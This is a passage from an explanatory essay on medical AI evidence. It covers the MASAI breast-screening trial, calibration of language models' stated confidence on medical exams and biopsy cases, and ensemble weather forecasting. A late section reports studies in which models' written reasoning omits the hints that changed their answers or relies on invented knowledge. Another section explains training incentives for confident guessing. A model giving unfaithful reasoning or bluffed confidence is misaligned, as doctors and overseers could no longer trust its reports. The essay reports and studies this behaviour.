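They also deny that one must choose between explanation and testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice. Developers use explanations to discard implausible models before anyone spends money on a trial, and doctors who notice an odd explanation can report it to the model's maintainers. Cinà also worked for Pacmed, a Dutch medical software company, so he had direct experience of this and an interest in the outcome.

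The two sides agree more about images than their papers' titles suggest, and the JAMA experiment supports Ghassemi's side on images. Cinà and colleagues have a better case on records, but they offer no experiment in which doctors caught a bad prediction by reading its explanation. Rudin's objection also applies to records, because the list of reasons comes from a separate method and may misdescribe the model.

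An explanation can also fail by being too long. In *What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018), 14 doctors rated their confidence in a neural network for heart failure as they received more information about it. They were less confident with the longest set of information than with some of the shorter ones. The sample was too small to establish much, and raising doctors' confidence is a doubtful goal if the model might be biased.

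### Letting the score choose the readers

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second reading finds a few more cancers but doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether screening programmes could use a model to select which mammograms need a second reading.

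The trial used Transpara, a commercial deep network that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers "calibrated" the score so that about a tenth of mammograms would fall at each whole number, which is a different sense of the word from the one used so far. A score of 10 is therefore a rank, not a probability. Ranks are enough for sorting scans, as long as somebody checks how many cancers are found at each score.

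Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. After each woman's examination, a computer assigned her at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the mammogram without the model. In the other group, the steps were:

1. Transpara scored the mammogram.
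2. One radiologist read it if the score was below 10, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the instructions were to read the image first and switch the marks on afterwards.
4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of scores, those of 9.8 or more. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

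A radiologist always made the final decision. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

MASAI therefore combined both uses of a score, and the researchers wanted the score to influence the readers. In the trial's 2023 safety analysis (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that a reader who knows a scan is high-risk should look harder, and one who knows it is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms.

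### Cancers found, and cancers that appeared later

The trial's main test was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published the results in January 2026. The interval cancer counts below come from their rates:

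| | With the model | Two readers, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the model found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues estimate that the model saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women screened, assuming 50 readings an hour.

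The trial does not show that the model reduces interval cancers, since the difference of 11 in the table could easily be chance. The rate with the model was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that criterion.

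The model's group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may account for part of the difference, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have caused symptoms later, and the purpose of screening is to find those early. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does not help her.

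The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were "in situ" cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of the common in situ type, which is the most likely to be harmless, though nine were intermediate grade. If the model mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer of them in this group.

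### Moving the threshold

The safety analysis reports how many cancers radiologists found at each level of the score, among the first 39,690 women whom the model scored:

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, below the 9.8 flag | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged | 490 | 136 | 278 |

The model ranks the women well, since the 490 it flagged were just over 1% of the group but had more than half of the cancers. The radiologists still recalled only 189 of the 490, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

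These counts make it possible to estimate what another threshold would have done. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At about five cancers per 1,000, that is roughly 9% of the total, so suppose that a single reader misses 9% of the cancers in the table and two readers miss none of them:

| Rule | Readings | Expected missed cancers |
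|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 79,380 | 0 |
| Two readers for scores of 8 and above | 48,916 | 0.5 |
| Two readers for scores of 10 (the trial's rule) | 42,565 | 3.2 |
| Two readers for flagged scans only | 40,180 | 9.7 |
| No reader for 1–7, one for 8–9, two for 10 | 12,101 | 8.7 |

Under the trial's rule, for example, one reader sees the 36 cancers with scores below 10 and misses 9% of them, or 3.2.

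Each step down the first four rows saves less work and leads to more missed cancers than the step before. Removing the second reader from scores of 1 to 7 saves about 1,100 hours of reading for each cancer missed. Removing it from scores of 8 and 9 saves 47 hours per missed cancer, and removing it from the unflagged scores of 10 saves only seven hours. We cannot use a statistic to decide which trade-off is acceptable, just as we could not use one to choose the threshold for ovarian surgery.

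In the last row, a programme that let the model clear low-scoring scans alone would miss slightly fewer cancers than one that kept a reader for every scan but limited the second reader to flagged scans, and it would need less than a third of the readings. MASAI did not test such a programme. Of the 440 recalls among women with scores below 10, 114 were for symptoms the women had reported themselves, and a programme with no reader for low-scoring scans would need another way to act on those symptoms. Lång and colleagues also say that legal questions remain unsettled when no doctor has looked at the scan.

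The 9% is a rough estimate of only the loss from dropping a reader. A single reader probably misses fewer of the obvious cancers and more of the faint ones, and the software's marks help with some of the faint ones. But the trial's whole procedure found more cancers than double reading did.

### Learning when to defer

People set MASAI's threshold by judgement. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns such rules from past cases. It needs the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past patient, and uses them to find the scores at which the model has been more reliable than the clinicians. It accepts the model's answer at those scores and defers to the clinicians at all others.

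Ordinary selective prediction refers a case to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is low. CoDoC also accounts for whether a doctor would do better. Suppose a model has low confidence in cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and has been right on 60% of them, while doctors have been right on 55%. Selective prediction would refer these cases, but CoDoC would use the model's predictions because doctors have been less accurate.

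On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These figures were calculated from old records, on the assumption that radiologists who receive only the deferred cases would read them as they did when those cases were mixed in with thousands of easy ones. The same doubt applies to the division of chest X-rays, and only a trial in a working clinic could settle it.

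### A larger study without random assignment

Germany has the most experience with AI-supported breast screening outside a trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with the help of a model. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* explains the software's "safety net". If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the model flags it as suspicious, the software highlights the area and prompts the radiologist to look again. Because the safety net interrupts radiologists only for the most serious kind of disagreement, a possible missed cancer, it may avoid some of the harm that middling probabilities did in the chest X-ray experiment.

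MedPath's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Demonstrates 17.6% Increase in Breast Cancer Detection in Real-World* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use the model. If they tended to use it on scans that already looked suspicious, the group with the model would have contained more cancers from the start. As with the TREWS sepsis alerts, statistical adjustment might not remove this difference. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

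EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study* mentions a possible 56.7% reduction in workload, but that figure was calculated after the study and has not been tested on patients. Interval cancers in PRAIM still needed follow-up when the paper appeared, so the study is mainly useful as a sign that gains like those in MASAI, the Swedish trial, can occur in routine practice at many sites. MASAI is much stronger evidence for the causal claim.

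### What a trial can settle about an opaque score

No radiologist in MASAI could have checked Transpara's reasoning, because it is a deep network and its owner does not share the code. The trial still gives good grounds for using it, because it randomly assigned women and so measured how they fare when radiologists act on the score, whatever the score is based on. The pneumonia project never had such evidence for its neural network. If Transpara had contained a fault as harmful as the asthma rule and affecting many women, it should have shown up in the interval cancers.

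The model could still have a fault that affects few women. Radiologists using it found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that is often faint on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. The difference may well be chance, but this is the only common type for which the model's group did worse, and a real weakness of that size would be hidden by the overall gain of 76 cancers. An intelligible model might let somebody look for the cause, but with this model the only remedy is more data.

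The result also comes from one version of the software, one make of mammography machine and one Swedish reading centre, where most radiologists were experienced and recalled only about 2% of women. The trial did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the local population has an immigrant background. Vendors update their software often, and the researchers are storing the trial's mammograms to test later versions on. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of its kind to have reported results. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* lists others under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, and says that several Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted such systems.

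MASAI also does not show how radiologists will behave after years of using the score. Their behaviour seems to have changed even during the 20 months of the trial. The model's group had 20% more cancers found than the control group after 80,000 women, and 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software and perhaps to trust it more.

More trust could become a problem at low scores. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But counting false alarms can only detect too much trust in high scores, not the missed cancers that result from trusting low scores too much. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 scans, so a reader checking 50 scans an hour would see one about every 100 hours. A reader who cleared all these scans without looking would be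 right more than 99.9% of the time, and the programme might not notice until the interval cancers appeared, up to two years later.

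## Language models answering medical questions: whether stated confidence can be trusted

In the MASAI trial, the software's developers had fixed the form of the risk score that radiologists received. With a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a doctor can type a question in ordinary words and then ask for a confidence level, which is given as a percentage and is often high. Researchers have checked these percentages against exam answers and biopsy results, and compared them with other measures of the same model's confidence.

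### Three ways to get a number

A language model is a very large neural network that continues a text. It calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a doctor asks about a 34-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a long flight, a fast pulse and a normal chest X-ray. The options are (A) a blood clot in the lung, (B) a panic attack, (C) pneumonia and (D) a heart attack. The model answers A. The doctor could measure its confidence in three ways:

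1. Read the token probabilities. Just before the model printed "A", it had calculated 72% for A, 19% for B, 6% for C and 3% for D, so the score is 72%.
2. Ask for a percentage. The model replies "95".
3. Repeat the question. In ten separate chats, the model writes out its reasoning and arrives at A eight times and B twice, so the score is 80%.

The 72% comes from the calculation that produced the answer. The model then generates the 95 as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ties it to the 72%.

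Repeating the question adds little if the model replies with a single letter, because random draws from the same four probabilities would give A about 72% of the time. Repetition is more useful when the model reasons first, since the reasoning can differ each time. Token probability is less informative in that case, because once the model has written reasoning that favours A, it is almost certain to answer A, even if doubts came up along the way. Free-text answers are harder to score because the same diagnosis can be worded in several ways. The model might put 40% on "pulmonary embolism", 20% on "PE" and 12% on "lung clot", and somebody has to recognise these as one diagnosis before adding them up.

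None of these scores is the woman's risk of having a clot. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn against treating the probability a model gives to its next word as a pre-test probability. Pre-test probability is the chance, before a test, that a patient has a disease. A calibrated 72% on an exam question means only that 72% of answers given that score would match the answer key.

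### Questions that have no right answer

Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of what they know, that reliable medical reasoning requires. Their evidence came from MetaMedQA, a set of questions that includes some with the right answer missing and some that nobody could answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint, put its 1,373 questions to two of OpenAI's models and asked for a confidence figure with each answer:

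| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUC of confidence (right answers against wrong ones) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4.1-nano on every measure, but GPT-4.1-nano is older and much smaller, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to age and how much to size. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers remained high. The calibration error alone doesn't show this, because it is averaged over all the questions, most of which had a right answer among the options.

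Patients' records often resemble the unanswerable questions because they lack the information needed to settle the diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested models on hospital records and found that the best off-the-shelf model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored only 5.7% for recognising diagnostic uncertainty. Further training on the task raised the scores to between 59% and 66%.

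Letting the model decline to answer may also help. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave models an option to abstain on multiple-choice questions, and removed necessary context from some of the questions. Most models became measurably less certain when they could abstain, but some, including GPT-4.1, did not.

### Which score finds the errors

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, they compared the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80% and came in multiples of five. GPT-3.5 typically gave its confidence as 100% but was right about 60% of the time.

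Across the nine models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.70, and token probability with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.87. GPT-4o had the best result on both. Applied to 1,000 questions, its published rates work out as follows, if a doctor rechecks every answer below the best cut-off:

| GPT-4o, 1,000 questions, 110 errors | Stated percentage | Token probability |
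|---|---|---|
| Answers the doctor rechecks | 384 | 283 |
| Errors among those answers | 81 | 96 |
| Errors nobody rechecks | 29 | 14 |

Token probability catches more errors for less work. But its best cut-off was 100% after rounding, so a doctor who accepted any answer above 95% would have let more errors through. The researchers also seem to have chosen the cut-offs on the same questions they used for testing, which makes the results in both columns look better than they should. Some companies don't release token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

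Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access, but the model must be run once for each answer. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier evidence that agreement can measure uncertainty, but points out that this evidence came from question-answering tasks, which differ from real health records. Repetition also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, just as repeated runs of a retinal network cannot reveal a shortcut they all share. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident by this measure despite low accuracy, which means that they often repeated the same wrong answer.

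The confidence percentages that models state have improved since 2024. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six models on 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, and a second prompt then asked it to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

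| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more by subject than by model. The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

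Part of each figure is due to chance. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still typically show a gap of two or three percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy, and a larger gap once the questions are split into groups. The skin result is therefore close to what chance alone could produce, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful. The preventive medicine result is too large to attribute to chance.

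### Blistering diseases: a different winner for each measure

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 biopsy-confirmed cases from real patients, 50 for each of four rare diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. For each case, each model received a photograph and the clinical details, but not the biopsy results, and had to divide 100% among the four diseases.

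Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Claude also had the better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.056, but its expected calibration error was three times as high, 0.251 against 0.083. A hospital's choice between the models would therefore depend on which of these two measures it used. The difference in Brier scores could be due to chance, but the difference in calibration error almost certainly isn't.

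Two hypothetical models each diagnose 100 patients. The first gets 92 right, with 70% confidence in each correct answer and 40% in each wrong one. The second gets 86 right, with 86% confidence in every answer. The second is perfectly calibrated, while the first has a calibration error of 0.31. But the first has the lower Brier score for its chosen answers, 0.096 against 0.120, because its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

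Claude behaved rather like the first model. Both models also labelled each answer as low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high confidence:

| Confidence label | Claude: answers | Claude: errors | Gemini: answers | Gemini: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 94 | 2 | 72 | 20 |
| High | 88 | 0 | 128 | 8 |

Claude was underconfident: its "moderate" answers were right 98% of the time. Yet a specialist who rechecked only its 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 errors. With Gemini, finding 20 of its 28 errors would have meant rechecking 72 answers. Claude was therefore more useful for a clinic that plans to refer doubtful cases, despite its worse calibration error. Recalibration on local patients could also correct Claude's low percentages, but it could not make Gemini's confidence better at identifying its errors.

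The test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic because the models had to choose among only four diseases, whereas a dentist has to consider many other causes of a sore mouth. Most of each model's errors were cases of linear IgA disease misdiagnosed as mucous membrane pemphigoid. The two models made 12 of these errors on the same patients, so asking a second model would not have exposed them.

### Letting a model skip doubtful bladder images

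Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested selective prediction in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*. They gave GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano images from inside the bladder, and each model returned a probability that the tissue was malignant. They set the thresholds for answering by assigning a penalty of 2 to a missed tumour, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to leaving the image to a urologist.

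Under these penalties, a calibrated model should call an image benign when the probability of malignancy, p, is below 7.5%, because the expected penalty, 2p, is then less than 0.15. It should call the image malignant when p is above 85%, because the expected penalty, 1 − p, is then less than 0.15. The thresholds that worked best for GPT-5 were 5% and 85%, so its probabilities were roughly right near the points where the best decision changes.

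With its best prompt, GPT-5 was right on 86.7% of the 1,433 images taken in ordinary white light. When it could abstain, it answered 62% of them and was right on 98.1% of those. This cut its errors from about 190 to about 17, roughly six of which were missed tumours.

GPT-5 would probably answer fewer than 62% of images in ordinary check-ups. The published rates imply that it answered about three-quarters of the malignant images but only about two-fifths of the benign ones. Most images in this collection showed tumours, but most images from routine surveillance would not, and GPT-5 would return most of those to the urologist. The weight of 2 given to a missed tumour is also low, since surgeons accept nine needless operations per cancer for ovarian tumours. With a weight of 9, the model should call an image benign only when it puts the probability of a tumour below 1.7%, so it would answer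 even fewer.

All the images came from 23 patients, and the 1,433 images apparently include the 287 that the researchers used to choose the thresholds. For GPT-5-Nano, the policy with the lowest penalty was to abstain on every image. This makes sense for a model whose confidence is uninformative, and a hospital should want to know this before buying it.

The newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Abou-Bakr and colleagues ran their tests through the companies' websites, which did not show exactly which build was running. A hospital would therefore have to repeat these tests on the version it uses and again after updates.

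### Why training rewards a confident guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for overconfidence. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they know the training process well.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no mistakes. A drug reaction described in a single case report is probably a similar kind of fact.

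Language models tend to be well calibrated after the first stage of training. At that point, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was weaker in the version doctors use, which has also been through a second stage where developers train it to give better answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

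They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only above 75% confidence, the deduction is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is −1 at 50%, zero at 75% and +0.6 at 90%, so answering pays only above the threshold.

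Suppose two models know exactly the same things. On 80 of 100 questions they have a good idea and are right 76 times, and on the other 20 they would be right eight times. One answers everything and the other says "I don't know" to the 20:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 84 | 16 | 0 | 84 | 36 |
| Admits ignorance | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76 | 64 |

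The usual score puts the guesser first, and a developer who trains for that score will get more guessing.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore trains a model to state a confidence q with each answer, and combines the usual reward for being right with a penalty based on the Brier score. In its simplest form, the reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. If p is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The model has no incentive to avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence, a concern the paper raises, because the reward for those answers is 0.

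The theory explains an incentive to bluff, but the evidence only partly fits it, since Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident about blistering diseases. A penalty for wrong answers also cannot help when a model's 90% confidence is unjustified. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which general benchmarks cannot do. A hospital can set penalties that do, as the costs in the bladder study show, though it has to choose them carefully.

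### Whether written reasoning makes the model readable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text can omit something that influenced the answer, because each step comes from billions of calculations that the text does not record. The written reasoning looks like the intelligibility that deep networks lack, since a doctor can read the argument and dispute a step. The model also uses the written steps to produce what follows, which it does not do with a heat map.

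Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has omitted what caused the change. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These were general exam questions and both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for medical questions or current models. Similar hints are common in medicine, though, because doctors give one whenever they type in a suspected diagnosis.

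Medical studies have mostly examined whether models give sound reasons for their answers. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, gave eight older models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B, 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked which part of the brain each seizure started in. Prompts that made the models reason step by step, with examples from a specialist, improved accuracy most consistently. But a clinical expert who read the reasoning found that some correct answers rested on invented medical knowledge and inaccurate citations, so writing out the steps can improve an answer even when the steps are false. Mixtral's reasoning was noticeably worse than GPT-4's in this way, although the two models had a similar balance of accuracy and confidence.

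The opposite case, a wrong answer with acceptable reasoning, is more dangerous for a doctor who relies on the reasoning. In the study of blistering diseases, two specialists rated the quality of each model's reasoning as poor, acceptable or good. They rated none of Claude's 200 responses as poor, so the reasoning was at least acceptable even in its 16 wrong diagnoses. They also judged that Claude had misidentified the key features in 16 responses, but a doctor still waiting for the biopsy has less information to check those features against. Claude had labelled 14 of the 16 as low confidence.

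## Medicines, weather forecasts, protein structures and sentencing: where opacity is accepted

A doctor who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning can still check how often its answers have been right. Several fields already judge tools by their results in this way. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, forecasters use neural networks to predict the weather, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins. Some American judges see a risk score calculated with a secret formula, though the evidence that such scores are accurate is much weaker.

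### Medicines: trials in place of mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. Regulators, doctors and patients accept such drugs because there is evidence that they help. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge opaque models in the same way. Grote calls this position "reliabilism" in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023).

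London starts from how little we know about causes in medicine. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the relevant theory is nearly complete. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments based on them have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene to protect against it, and they developed cancer more often than the control group did.

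A good trial is therefore better evidence than a plausible explanation. If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, more patients will get a wrong diagnosis, and the model's explanation may also be mistaken. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless another benefit outweighs those errors.

He doesn't think accuracy on old records is enough. Regulators should approve a model only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers should test it on data from several places and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. The MASAI breast screening trial came close to this standard.

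London blames the asthma problem in the pneumonia project on the planned use of the network, not on its opacity. He thinks a readable model can make such misuse more tempting, because people may mistake its associations for causes. But the pneumonia team noticed the problem because of a readable rule.

Grote mainly objects that a model's trial results carry over to new places less well than a drug's. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local cameras, patients and ways of labelling data. A model can therefore fail at another hospital in the same city. Practice can also change within one hospital. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so a policy of prescribing them earlier would have changed what that input meant.

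The difference is one of degree. Philosophers also dispute how far drug trials apply to patients unlike the participants, and antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant. London's conditions already include testing in several places, so Grote's point is best taken as a reason to repeat those tests more often than for a drug. It does not by itself favour readable models, since Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, although transparency helps developers find the shortcuts that would make the model fail.

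Grote also objects to the role that London's view leaves for doctors. If a model's record is the only reason to trust it, a doctor has little basis for overriding it in a particular case and will tend to defer. He cites evidence that junior doctors already do this, which may stop them from becoming experts. A good record also doesn't show that the model is right about the current patient. Drug trials have the same limitation, since they measure average effects, but a doctor can often see whether a drug is working and stop it if it isn't.

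Other philosophers argue that preferring accuracy to intelligibility could itself be the lethal prejudice. A model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors and patients respond to it well, so a slightly less accurate model that they understand might lead to better health, but nobody has shown that it does. In the JAMA experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, although a heat map is a post-hoc explanation and a readable model might do better. A trial that gave some doctors a readable model and others an opaque one could answer the question by London's own standard.

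In 2021, Durán and Jongsma proposed a broader version of reliabilism that bases trust in a model on validation, robustness tests, its history of use and expert knowledge. Grote likes these conditions but finds them too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable model be right more often than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one would qualify.

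### Weather: a new test every day

Weather forecasters can check a model far more often than doctors can. Since July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a neural network, AIFS ENS, in regular service alongside its older physics-based system. The network has 229 million parameters, learned from decades of past weather (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). Nobody can tell from those parameters why it forecasts rain on a given day. National weather services accept this, and 17 of them are working with ECMWF to build machine learning into their own forecasting (ECMWF, *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*).

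ECMWF introduced the current version on 12 May 2026. Four times a day, it produces an "ensemble" of 51 forecasts for the next 15 days. They differ because most start from slightly different estimates of the present weather and the network adds random noise to its calculations. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict rain in Vienna on Thursday, the chance of rain is 20%.

These percentages are calibrated only if the forecasts differ from one another by the right amount. Earlier networks learned to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which made their predictions too smooth and too similar. AIFS ENS learned by minimising a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For forecasts x₁, x₂ and so on, and an observed value y, this is

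CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first average is the distance from the forecasts to the observation, and the second is the distance between forecasts, taken over all pairs, including each forecast with itself. A lower score is better. Suppose the temperature on three days is 10, 13 and 16 degrees. An ensemble with four forecasts of 13 every day scores 3, 0 and 3, an average of 2. An ensemble with forecasts of 11, 12, 14 and 15 every day scores 2.125, 0.625 and 2.125, an average of about 1.6. Both are centred on 13, but the second does better because its spread allows for some uncertainty. Too much spread also raises the score. Forecasts of 5, 9, 17 and 21 every day average 2.5.

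To check an ensemble of 50 forecasts, forecasters sort the values for one place and time from lowest to highest. The observation can then fall in any of 51 slots, including one below the lowest forecast and one above the highest. If the ensemble is calibrated, all the slots are equally likely, so over many days each should receive about 2% of the observations. Conformal prediction relies on the same reasoning about ranks. If too many observations fall in the two outer slots, the forecasts were too close together and the ensemble was overconfident.

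Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, made this check for wind speed at 9,246 weather stations over 79 days in late 2025. This gave them about 700,000 observations for each forecast day from 1 to 15. Nearby stations often share the same weather, so the observations are not all independent, but they still far outnumber the outcomes a hospital could collect in the same time.

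Both of ECMWF's systems were strongly overconfident, and the network's CRPS was about 4% higher (worse) than the physics-based system's. Before any correction, both did worse than a forecast that used only the station's 50 most recent wind measurements. Part of the network's disadvantage may come from its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km.

Kocsis and Baran then applied a standard correction. For each station, they replaced the ensemble with a bell curve cut off at zero, whose centre μ and width σ depend on the ensemble's mean m and variance S²:

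μ = a + b²m

σ² = c² + d²S²

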